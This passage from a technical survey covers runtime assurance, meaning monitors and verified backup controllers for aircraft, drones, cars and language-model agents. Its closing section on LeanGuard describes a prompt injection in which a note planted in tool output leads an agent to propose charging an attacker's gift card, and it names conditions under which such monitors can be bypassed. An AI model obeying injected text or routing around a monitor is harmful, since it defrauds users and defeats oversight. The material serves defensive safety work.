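If T is 1 second and the descent is the only plan, the state in the simpler version of the example is safeable when the aircraft will take at least 11.6 seconds to come within 500 feet. It is critical between 10.6 and 11.6 seconds, and unsafe below 10.6 seconds.

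In a safeable state, the AI controller may take any action. In a critical state, it may continue only if its action is also the next step of a safe plan. Otherwise, the steering function takes over and follows a safe plan. The steering function therefore doesn't intervene until the last check at which a safe plan is certain to exist.

The proof that a safe choice always remains is another induction on the checks. Suppose the state is safeable or critical at some check.

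- If it is safeable, some plan σ passes with a wait of T in front of it. After the wait, what remains is σ itself, so by the second property σ passes at the next check.
- If it is critical, the controller follows a plan that passes. By the same property, the rest of that plan passes at the next check. The plan cannot run out, because its last action can continue indefinitely.

Either way, at least one safe plan is available at the next check, and therefore at every later check. The first property rules out a violation between checks.

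Here, the recoverable set R in the basic safety theorem is the set of states in which at least one plan passes. This removes the need to find a single invariant for the whole system, and adding a plan can only enlarge R. But if the dictionary is small, a state may be labelled unsafe even though a manoeuvre outside the dictionary would have worked.

If an unexpected event puts the aircraft in an unsafe state, the controller picks the plan with the largest guaranteed separation. For example, if a climb guarantees 60 feet and a descent guarantees 30, it advises the climb. Most of the monitors described so far don't rank plans this way once their model has failed.

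### The test on ACAS X

Kouskoulas and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation collision-avoidance system. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Its advice comes mainly from a huge lookup table computed by trading off collision risk against the number of alerts. The table is hard to reason about directly, so the team compared its advice with what the formula permits.

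In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues examined 589,560 states of an ACAS X prototype, with the system running in both aircraft. In 29,295 of them, about 5%, the system gave advice that was not guaranteed to be safe although safe advice existed. Full simulations of these states produced 3,301 near mid-air collisions. In all of these collisions, the aircraft were approaching each other slowly, at a horizontal speed of 10 to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, an intruder can stay within horizontal range for 10 seconds, which leaves more time for the altitudes to cross. The developers were working on this flaw when the paper appeared.

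The 2019 controller's dictionary contained seven plans, each with one or two pieces of advice. The tests used 12,109 encounters built around states in which a pilot who followed the advice of an earlier version of ACAS X could still have a near collision. The safety controller prevented every near collision when the sensors behaved as the proof assumed.

The researchers then added realistic sensor noise that the proof did not cover. In one recorded encounter, the estimated horizontal distance jumped from 50 to 800 feet while the true distance fell from 600 to 500. With this noise, near collisions occurred in about 90% of encounters under ACAS X alone and about 45% with the safety controller added. The safety controller did even better alone. In the combined version, its assessment was only one of the weights in ACAS X's choice, so ACAS X could overrule it, whereas the theorem requires the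 safety controller's decision to be final.

In 500,000 typical encounters, adding the safety controller lowered the estimated risk of a near collision by 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. If the two estimates are independent, this reduction is less than twice their combined uncertainty, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. It suggests the safety controller did no harm in ordinary traffic.

Only part of the controller has a machine-checked proof. Using the theorem prover Coq, Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that aircraft stay within the computed altitude limits and that the formula correctly determines whether those limits are far enough apart. They also proved the algorithm that computes the guaranteed separation correct, and used Coq to generate its code. They present the switching logic as pseudo-code with an argument in prose, and report no machine-checked proof of it. The 2019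 controller also assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the advice within the allowed delay.

### Handing over in time

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center machine-checked the switching argument for a general Simplex system in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. The ACAS X work had made that argument only in prose. Their proof builds on an embedding of differential dynamic logic, the language of the ModelPlex proofs, in the theorem prover PVS. They call the steering function a reversionary controller.

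Their rule uses a safety property S, a condition M that the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a hand-over condition G. The system is always safe if an engineer can prove that:

1. at the start, S holds, and so does M or G
2. from any state in S, the AI controller under this monitor keeps S true and always ends in a state where M or G holds
3. from any state in G, the reversionary controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

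The second condition ensures that detection comes early enough. When a check finds that M has failed, G must still hold, and G describes the states in which the backup still has enough room to avoid a collision. The AI controller can remain an unspecified function with known limits.

In their example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a fixed point. Suppose the point is 100 metres away and the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s takes 50 metres, so G can require a position of at most 50 metres and a speed of at most 20 m/s. As with the car and the wall, M must be stricter than G, because the vehicle may keep accelerating until the next check.

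For a distance L and an acceleration A, a sufficient position limit in M is

(√L − τ√A)²/2.

With checks every second, the limit is 32 metres. A vehicle that started from rest can be travelling at most 16 m/s at that point. At that speed, another second of full acceleration takes it to exactly 50 metres and 20 m/s. With checks every 2 seconds the limit is 18 metres, and with checks every 5 seconds it is zero. Slagel and colleagues did not discover that τ needs an upper limit until they were working through the proof.

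The formula printed in their paper, (√(AL) − τ)²/2, is slightly different. Its units are inconsistent, and it agrees with the formula above only when A is 1. In this example it gives a limit of 180 metres, well past the point where the vehicle must stop. PVS checks its own input files, not the typeset paper, so an engineer who copies a threshold by hand can lose the guarantee.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, add rules for returning control and apply the framework to drones. In one example, a drone meets an intruder head-on between buildings, and its reversionary controller sidesteps while continuing forward. Moving sideways by a distance D takes √(2D/A) seconds. If both aircraft fly at up to V, the monitor must hand over when the gap is no larger than

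D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D at 10 metres, a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a top speed of 15 m/s and checks every half second, this comes to 85 metres. If the gap is just above 85 metres at one check, it can shrink to 70 metres by the next. The sidestep takes 2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 60 metres, so the drone is 10 metres to the side just as the intruder comes within 10 metres ahead. The AI controller regains control once the intruder is more than 10 metres behind.

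For this drone, Slagel and colleagues also prove that the system can return to a state in which M holds. The rule they use establishes only that some run of the reversionary controller leads there, not that every run does. Their example of one drone following another needs the same care as the braking formula, because the printed threshold omits the distance that the follower can close before the next check.

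### Recoverable sets from Lyapunov functions

For many controllers, engineers can calculate a recoverable set directly instead of proving each manoeuvre by hand. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which the textbook *Underactuated Robotics* describes as a generalisation of energy. This function V of the state is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the backup controller runs. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way, falling until the marble rests at the bottom.

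V cannot rise under the backup controller, so for a chosen level c, the system can never leave the set of states where V ≤ c. If this set also lies inside the safe set S, it is a recoverable set.

Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of a line. Let x be its distance from the line and v its sideways speed. The backup controller commands an acceleration of −2x − 3v, which pulls the drone back and damps its motion. For linear systems like this one, solving a small matrix equation gives a Lyapunov function. Here one solution is

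V = 1.25x² + 0.5xv + 0.25v²,

and differentiating it along the drone's motion gives a rate of change of −x² − v², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The largest level set that fits between x = −1 and x = 1 is V ≤ 1. The motors must be able to deliver about 6.1 m/s², the most that the backup commands anywhere in this set.

At x = 0.5 and v = 1, V is 0.81, so the backup can recover. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the AI controller proposes holding this speed, the drone would be at x = 0.6 with V = 1 at the next check. This is exactly on the boundary, so the monitor allows it. If the AI controller proposes accelerating outwards at 5 m/s², V would reach 1.52, so the monitor rejects the command.

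The set leaves out some states from which the backup would succeed. At x = 0.8 and v = 1, V is 1.45, yet solving the equations shows that the backup would turn the drone around at 0.94 metres. A monitor based on V would have intervened earlier than necessary. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (Fici and Ducard, 2026) leaves out fewer recoverable states for a two-wheeled balancing robot by starting from a certified Lyapunov set and adding states that lead into it.

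A safe set around one target also provides little assurance about a drone that has to travel elsewhere. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes a mission as a chain of waypoints, each at the centre of its own safe set. The drone moves through the chain by switching its target from one waypoint to the next.

### Choosing among several backups

Jäger and colleagues, whose wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, build larger recoverable sets by combining advance calculation with information about the path ahead. The calculation has two stages:

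1. Find a Lyapunov-style ellipse around the path from which the backup controller recovers at every curvature the path may have.
2. Divide the remaining states into cells and the curvatures into narrow ranges. For each cell and range, compute an enclosure of everywhere the robot could go. Keep the cell if the robot stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. Otherwise split the cell and try again, up to a limit.

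This took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. At runtime, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts only states that are safe for all of them. On a gentle left-hand bend, it can ignore the restrictions for a sharp right-hand bend.

The researchers compared 24 settings of a path-following controller and kept two as backups. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s. The AI controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor can switch to the faster backup once the robot reaches a state from which that backup is safe.

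In simulation, the AI controller could stray up to 0.71 metres from the path before the monitor handed control to the pair of backups, compared with 0.60 and 0.66 metres when each backup was used alone. On the real robot, only the pair still failed with a look-ahead of ten periods. The violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup.

The argument also has a gap when the path's curvature changes. Each calculation assumes that the curvature stays within one range for the whole recovery. Jäger and colleagues state that a robot whose state is safe for two ranges will also recover if the path moves from one to the other. This does not follow, because after one second on a left-hand bend, the robot may no longer be in a state from which it could handle a right-hand one. The simulated paths changed curvature without causing a violation, so the gap may rarely matter in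 practice.

In the last test, the AI controller was a neural network trained on human driving, and the look-ahead was twelve periods. In three runs on an urban track, the backups intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

### Learned recovery

All these backups operate where their models are reliable, which excludes a car sliding on ice. Expert drivers regain control of such a car by drifting, or steering and accelerating while the tyres slide. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a neural network to do the same. The network first learned to race in simulation, where it discovered without being taught that drifting was the fastest way around corners. They then retrained it to bring an out-of-control car back to straight driving without leaving its lane.

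They tested it from 294 simulated starting states, many of them far more extreme than any in training:

| Controller | States recovered |
|---|---|
| Steering-only path tracker | 38 |
| Model predictive controller | 43 |
| Network trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Network trained only on racing | 95 |
| Network trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

The path tracker cannot brake, and the predictive controller uses a simplified tyre model. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to beat the best predictive controllers that can drift.

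They also ran 179 tests on a physical one-tenth-scale car. From the easiest of three starting states, the network recovered in all 30 runs and the path tracker in 21. From the hardest, the network recovered in 15 of 30 runs and the path tracker in none. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position and speed, which a car on the road would have to estimate with its own sensors.

These are strong results for a controller, but they don't provide a recoverable set. The basic safety theorem requires a steering function that succeeds from every state in R, and Ilie and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact boundary of the recoverable states. Even 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The results don't follow a simple pattern across the tested states either, since the network failed from one of the 38 states that the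 much weaker path tracker could handle.

A proof would identify a set of states from which the network always recovers, under a stated model of the tyres and the road. A monitor could then let the AI controller drive closer to the limit, because it could check whether the network could still save the car. Such a proof is a long way off for a network of this size. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* covers a much simpler game, in which two aircraft approach at constant horizontal speed and a network with two layers of 16 units controls only vertical acceleration. The recovery network has two layers of 128 units and drives a car whose model has nine state variables and 53 parameters.

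A designer could use the learned controller sooner as a last resort, for states outside the proved recoverable set. The safety proof would not depend on the controller, and a car already sliding would have a better chance than with a backup designed for tyres that grip.

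## Backups and certificates checked while the system runs

A network that recovers a skidding car from only some states can't serve as a verified steering function, but a monitor can still use it by checking each recovery plan from the car's current state. A computer can often do this by predicting the plan's outcome before the car commits to it. The monitor stores each plan that passes, so if the next plan fails, it still has the last one that passed.

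### A stored way back

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this idea to enforce temporal-logic rules on physical systems. In their example, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, a car must be moving faster than 2 m/s when it passes a clock tower 2.54 m from the start.

An algorithm turns the rule into a monitor automaton with three states. The automaton starts in "inconclusive". It moves to "true" if the car passes the tower fast enough, or to "false" if the car passes too slowly. It then stays in that state, because nothing that happens later can change whether the car followed the rule.

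The car also has a backup controller, which brakes. At a distance x from the start, the backup can stop the car before the tower if the speed is at most 1.66 − 0.69x. The backup's verified region consists of these states and every state in which the automaton has reached "true".

A car that stayed in this region could never pass the tower, because the speed limit falls to zero before it gets there. Abate and colleagues therefore let the main controller leave the region if it can show a way back. At every step, the monitor does the following:

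1. It asks the main controller for the next few commands it intends to issue.
2. It simulates the car and the automaton together under those commands. If the model includes disturbances, it computes an enclosure of every state they could lead to.
3. If the sequence ends inside the backup's region, the monitor applies the first command and stores the rest.
4. If not, it applies the commands it stored at the previous step, and then hands over to the backup.

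The monitor only needs to check where the sequence ends, because a plan that broke the rule along the way would leave the automaton stuck in "false", which is outside the region.

Suppose each step lasts half a second and the car has no drag.

- **Step 1.** The car is at 1 m, moving at 0.9 m/s, just inside the backup's region. The driver proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for two steps. The simulation puts the car at 1.7 m and 1.9 m/s, then at 2.9 m and 2.9 m/s. It would pass the tower at about 2.6 m/s, so the plan ends in "true". The monitor applies the first command and stores the second.
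- **Step 2.** The car is at 1.7 m, moving at 1.9 m/s, and the driver now proposes to coast. The car would pass the tower at 1.9 m/s, so the monitor rejects the proposal and applies the stored command, which is to accelerate.
- **Step 3.** The car is at 2.9 m and has passed the tower fast enough. The backup takes over, and braking can no longer break the rule.

The verified backup would not have helped at step 2, where its guarantee holds only up to 0.49 m/s. The system kept to the rule by following the stored plan, which sped it up.

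The theorem is that if the car starts in the backup's region, every run obeys the rule. The proof is by induction on the steps. At each step, either a new sequence passes the check or the monitor has the remainder of an old one. That remainder leads back to the region because the earlier check covered every disturbance, and inside the region the backup can keep obeying the rule forever. In the published algorithm, the backup then keeps control permanently, but Abate and colleagues note that the monitor could return control to the main controller without losing the guarantee.

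The formula Abate and colleagues print is slightly wrong for this purpose. It requires that the car not be past the tower "until" it is past the tower and fast. Under the usual definition of "until", the car must eventually be past the tower and fast, so a car that the backup stops short of the tower would violate the formula. The automaton enforces the weaker rule they state in words, which, unlike the formula, a monitor can enforce.

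A test of the method used a one-tenth-scale race car with a human at the controls. The monitor delayed the driver's inputs by 250 milliseconds so that it could treat them as a plan. In the reported run, the driver made a safe proposal and then a risky one, and the stored plan carried the car past the tower at sufficient speed. This shows that the mechanism runs on real hardware, although the delay makes the throttle lag.

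### Black-box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup region in advance. The main controller proposes one command, and a second unverified controller adds a sequence of commands meant to keep the system safe afterwards. The monitor, called the decision module, accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that following it and then repeating its last command forever never leads to a forbidden state under any disturbance in the model.

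The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays safe if it starts with a permanently safe sequence in memory and the decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences. This holds whatever the two controllers produce, even if they produce nothing. When a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and continues with the stored sequence. SOTER's drone crashed when its safe controller ran late. In this design, the emergency commands are already in memory, but the decision module still has to run on schedule.

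A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, about transparency. The main controller keeps control at every step if its commands always leave some safe continuation, the second controller always finds one, and the decision module always recognises it. No real system will meet all of these conditions, but when the monitor intervenes too often, an engineer can check which of them fail.

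A computer can't simulate an infinite future, so each sequence has to end in a situation that can be proved safe with a short argument, such as a parked car or a landed drone. This part of the proof must still be done in advance, and it is easy to get wrong. In the first case study, robots crossing a circle must stay at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module accepts a plan if the robots keep this distance during the plan and the straight paths they would follow afterwards don't cross. But two robots driving towards each other on parallel tracks 1 unit apart also pass this test, even though they will later be only 1 unit apart. A better test is whether the distance between each pair has started to grow, because two objects moving at constant velocities never approach each other again after that. Mehmood and colleagues use a test of this kind in their second case study.

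With 12 robots, the decision module rejected 10 proposals. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other.

In the second study, simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle and must stay at least 1,500 feet apart. Their turn commands come from neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers only two aircraft, so this scenario is well outside the conditions usually studied.

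| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

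Computing time depends heavily on the model. For seven robots with simple linear motion, the decision module took about 1.5 milliseconds to enclose all future positions under sensor error, and about 2 milliseconds under disturbances. For the nonlinear F-16 model, the module simulated a single trajectory without wind or sensor error, running about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, predicting one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, takes about 16 seconds, but the controllers make a new decision every 2 seconds, so a real system would have to run the simulations in parallel. It would also need enclosures to account for wind. Mehmood and colleagues describe such enclosures as intractable for large nonlinear systems.

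### When to switch to the backup

A monitor that always checks whether the backup could take over one step from now can be too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot that has to get down a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall.

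Model predictive shielding lets the main controller act if the robot could follow it for a tenth of a second and then still reach a refuge. In tests, the robot retreated to the refuge every time an obstacle approached and never reached its goal. Another method, gatekeeper, checks many possible moments, up to 10 seconds ahead, for switching to the backup controller and picks the latest one that still gets the robot to safety. The robot left the refuge once gatekeeper could confirm that it would reach safety later, and the goal itself counted as safe. Over five runs, the main controller was in charge 87.5% of the time under gatekeeper and 55.3% under model predictive shielding.

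Each decision took gatekeeper about 11 milliseconds instead of 1.3, but testing the switching times in parallel removed the difference. The need for prediction is a greater drawback. To approve a switch 10 seconds ahead, the monitor needs an accurate prediction of what the main controller and the obstacle will do in the meantime. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains that if no new candidate trajectory passes, gatekeeper keeps the one it has already committed to. It therefore also needs a valid trajectory at the start.

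### Learned proofs of safety

Another way to avoid a difficult proof is to train a neural network to provide one. The usual target is a barrier function, which resembles a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a number B that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero at the start. Wherever B is not negative, it must also satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the car approaching the wall, 2d − v² is a barrier function under full braking. It is negative when the car is past the wall, and full braking keeps it constant.

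Researchers call a network that plays this role a neural certificate. Training makes violations of the conditions rare but doesn't rule them out, and a certificate proves nothing about a system that passes through a region where the conditions fail. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, check the conditions at the states the system visits and retrain the network on the violations they find. This can improve the certificate, but it gives no guarantee about the next state.

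In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate in the region the system is about to enter. This can require far fewer checks than verifying the whole space. For example, a grid with 100 points along each side of a six-dimensional space has a trillion points, while a single path through that space needs only about 100.

Every ε seconds, the monitor observes the system and encloses all the states the system could reach within h + 2ε, where h is the warning time the fail-safe needs, for example to stop a vehicle. One ε covers the time the check takes, and the other covers the wait until the next verdict. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes within ε, a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate stays valid for at least another h seconds.

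The implementation handles networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many small cells, so the barrier conditions become linear inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The monitor starts checking cells only if an unsafe state is within reach. It then searches for the boundary where B = 0 and works outwards from cell to cell.

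The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite docking with another, with a command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to prove a certificate with two layers of 8 units, but had not finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor found violations of the larger certificate in 5 simulated runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 runs with a 20-second lookahead. It raised no warnings about the certificates that the verifier had proved correct.

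The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within 0.1 seconds. But the theorem requires every check to be on time, and the average doesn't show that every check was. Checks also take longest near the edge of the certified region, where there are more cells to examine and the least time to spare. If checks regularly take longer than ε, Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several in parallel, each looking further ahead to make up for the delay. This preserves a similar guarantee if the delay is constant.

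When a check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe. The designer has to supply the fail-safe and prove that it works, because the certificate covers only the original controller. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may come too late if the system is already close to an unsafe state.

Verifying certificates in advance has also become faster, which weakens the case for verifying them at runtime. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) replace the network and its slopes with simple upper and lower bounds, and split the state space further wherever the bounds are too loose. They took 1.7 seconds to verify a certificate that took an older solver 635 seconds, and 145 seconds to verify a larger one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. But another certificate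 with only two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and three million regions, so network size is a poor guide to difficulty. A designer who can wait 36 minutes once should verify in advance, because the system then doesn't have to repeat the work on a deadline.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

All these checks assume that the monitor has correct information about the state of the world. For a self-driving car, getting that information is often the hardest part. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor can't solve this problem. A monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection will stop the car whenever it snows, but one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snow from a motorcycle is probably too complicated to verify.

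In this design, the main controller must send the monitor a certificate with each action. The certificate is a package of evidence that this particular action is safe. It contains sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to present but can't invent any. The controller may need sophisticated software to find good evidence, but the monitor's check can be simple.

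The main example uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Each reading shows that nothing blocks the straight line from the scanner to the point where the beam was reflected. To justify driving on, the controller removes the readings that it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor checks three things:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach all the edges of the lane
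- neighbouring points are no further apart than a fixed limit.

If the horizontal limit is 10 cm, any obstacle wider than that must cover at least one point in any row that crosses it, and that point would show a shorter distance. If a controller mistakes a branch for snow and deletes the branch's readings, it leaves a gap, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. They also argue that the specification rules out obstacles above a certain size, but the height limit they state is too small. Suppose rows may be 10 cm apart and each point may lie up to 2 cm above or below its row. If the points in one row are 2 cm above it and those in the next row down are 2 cm below it, the gap is 14 cm, but their formula gives a limit of 12 cm. A solver had checked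 the argument only along a single line, where this problem doesn't arise.

Researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car drive on when the lane was clear and blocked it when the researchers made the controller delete the readings from the cables. The monitor can miss tall, thin obstacles because the guarantee covers only those that exceed both the width and the height limit. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The lidar test did not include signatures, but in a separate timing test the fastest method signed and verified 100 readings in 1.4 milliseconds.

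Jackson and colleagues also built a certificate for lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and the lane lines it has found, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected a real but faded line, and it failed when queueing cars hid the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for real driving.

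Camera evidence is weaker than lidar evidence because a bright line in an image may not be paint. A Tesla almost hit a concrete barrier, apparently after mistaking a reflection for a lane line. The researchers took one image from dashcam footage of the incident and confirmed that the monitor would reject its lines. They also raised one strip of tape above the floor so that it looked like a proper lane line to the camera. A version of the monitor that also used lidar rejected it because the strip was not on the ground. However, that version gets the ground's position from the controller without evidence, so the software that finds the ground is part of the trusted base.

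Certified Control also introduces a new reason for the car to stop, because the monitor blocks even a safe action if a bug prevents the controller from assembling its evidence. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable for a car whose software has failed, but admit that it is a problem when stopping is risky.

### When no plan passes

A stored plan can be relied on only while the prediction behind it holds. Suppose a car has stored a plan to pull over, and a cyclist whom the model didn't allow for enters the shoulder. The stored plan is no longer safe, and if no new plan passes the check, the monitor has no verified plan to use. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, brakes in this situation, but it doesn't require the braking to pass the check it applies to recovery manoeuvres. *Planning to Stop* (2026), which builds on Certified Control, includes an emergency brake in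 what it verifies. Its guarantee holds only for the period that the evidence covers, and it requires correct enclosures and a controller that carries out the plan as written.

This kind of monitor also needs a safe plan when it starts. The robots began at rest and the F-16s had a plan to fly in circles, so a safe first plan was easy to find. An engineer who switches on the monitor mid-flight would first have to find one.

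*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that such guarantees depend on the state estimate, the model, the assumed uncertainty, the existence of a feasible solution and the solver finding it in time. Manoeuvres proved in advance and shields also depend on a correct state and model, but their designers can spend months on the proof, while an online check must finish in a fraction of a second. Online checks are still worth using for plants that nobody can verify in advance. Where a designer can verify even a small region, the approach of Abate and colleagues looks better, because each plan only has to lead back to that region. This takes a short prediction, and the advance proof covers all the time after that.

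## Language-model agents: verified policy checks and proved repairs

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to software functions such as "cancel reservation" or "send email". Here the plant is a booking database or a mailbox, and the AI controller is the model that chooses the next call. A monitor can check each call before it runs, as the tank and robot monitors checked each command.

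Monitoring an agent's calls is in one respect easier than monitoring a car, because a database mostly stays as it is while the monitor runs, whereas a car keeps moving. Refusing a call leaves the database unchanged, so it is usually a safe steering function. It can be unsafe partway through a task, for example when an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one. The harder problems are writing the right rules and giving the monitor accurate information.

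Without a monitor, violations can easily go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, and the policy exists only as text in the model's instructions. With GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

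### LeanGuard's admission rule

LeanGuard (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, *LEANGUARD*, 2026) intercepts a model's tool calls and checks them against a policy written in Lean 4. Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proofs cover the same definitions that run. The model makes ordinary tool calls and never writes rules or proofs.

A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit authorises a class of calls, a requirement must hold whenever it applies, and a forbid blocks a call outright. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the permits that apply to a call, r₁, r₂ and so on the requirements, and f₁, f₂ and so on the forbids, LeanGuard allows the call exactly when

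(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no evaluation error.

So a call needs at least one permit, and no permit can override an unmet requirement or a forbid.

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds for orders that the shop has already refunded, and one order's record has no refund status. A program that treated the missing status as "not refunded" would not apply the rule and could allow a second refund. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

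Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, covering 43 tools across τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's policy text and people corrected them. If both misread part of the policy, the proofs would not catch the error.

### Rules about earlier events

Many rules depend on what has already happened. LeanGuard has three operators for them:

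- PREVIOUS p: p held at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE p: p held at some earlier event, for example "the agent has read this order's status".
- p SINCE q: p has held continuously since an event at which q held, for example "the customer has stayed logged in since passing the identity check".

A rule can limit each operator to a time window, such as the last ten minutes. It can also limit the operator to events about the same customer, conversation or resource. Without this second limit, reading one order's status could count as having read another's.

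The operators refer only to past events, which suits irreversible actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that no monitor can enforce "every payment is later confirmed" without blocking some legitimate payments, because the money is gone before the monitor can check for a confirmation. A monitor can enforce "every payment needs an earlier confirmation" without this problem.

To prove that LeanGuard evaluates these operators correctly, Sankar and colleagues needed an independent definition of the operators. They used LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. Its operators refer to later points in a sequence, so the proof orders the history from the newest event to the oldest. "At some earlier event" then becomes "at some later point in the sequence", which LeanLTL already defines.

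A Lean proof shows that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula. A further proof extends this result to the whole admission decision. Lean checks the proofs once, when engineers build the policy, so checking a tool call at runtime takes only an ordinary calculation.

### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

The soundness theorem has two parts. Whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the logical meaning of the admission rule, and the runtime sends a call to its tool only after LeanGuard has allowed it. To conclude that the agent can't make any change that the policy denies, two assumptions are needed:

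1. The facts that LeanGuard receives faithfully reflect the real environment.
2. Every tool call with consequences passes through LeanGuard.

The first assumption fails if the software that looks up an order returns the wrong owner. The second fails if the agent can also reach the database through an unmonitored command line.

Of the four meanings of "provably correct", this theorem establishes only that the monitor matches its specification.

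### A retail exchange

In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. An attacker has planted a note in text that one of the agent's tools returns, which is called a prompt injection. In the note, the attacker tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has already approved.

1. The agent follows the note and proposes an exchange paid with that gift card.
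2. LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the shop's database and consults its journal of earlier events. The order belongs to the customer, but the gift card isn't on the customer's account, and the journal contains no confirmation. The note doesn't count as evidence, because text in a tool's output never does.
3. LeanGuard denies the call. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.
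4. The software around the model shows the exact exchange to the customer on a trusted screen, and the customer confirms it.
5. The agent issues the call again, now with a payment method from the account. LeanGuard allows it, records that the exchange is under way, and only then runs the tool.

The confirmation works once, and only for this action with these arguments, for this order in its current state, so the agent can't use approval of a 20-dollar charge to make a 200-dollar one.

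LeanGuard writes its journal entry before the tool runs because a connection can fail halfway. The agent might get no reply, assume that the exchange failed and try again. Because the entry is already in the journal, LeanGuard refuses a second exchange while the outcome of the first is unknown. However, a customer whose exchange did fail has to wait until someone discovers the failure.

The theorem guarantees that an unused confirmation exists in the records, but not that the customer meant to give it. In the experiments, another language model acted as the trusted screen, and it sometimes got the customer's intent wrong. One recorded approval left out a limit the customer had set on the payment.

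### Proof-guided repair

After a denial, the agent has to find a permitted call by itself. Proof-guided repair lets Lean look for one. If x stands for the arguments of the denied call, Lean searches a list of candidates for an x′ such that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ the policy allows the call with x′.

EditOK is a condition, supplied by the designer, that describes which changes preserve the user's intent.

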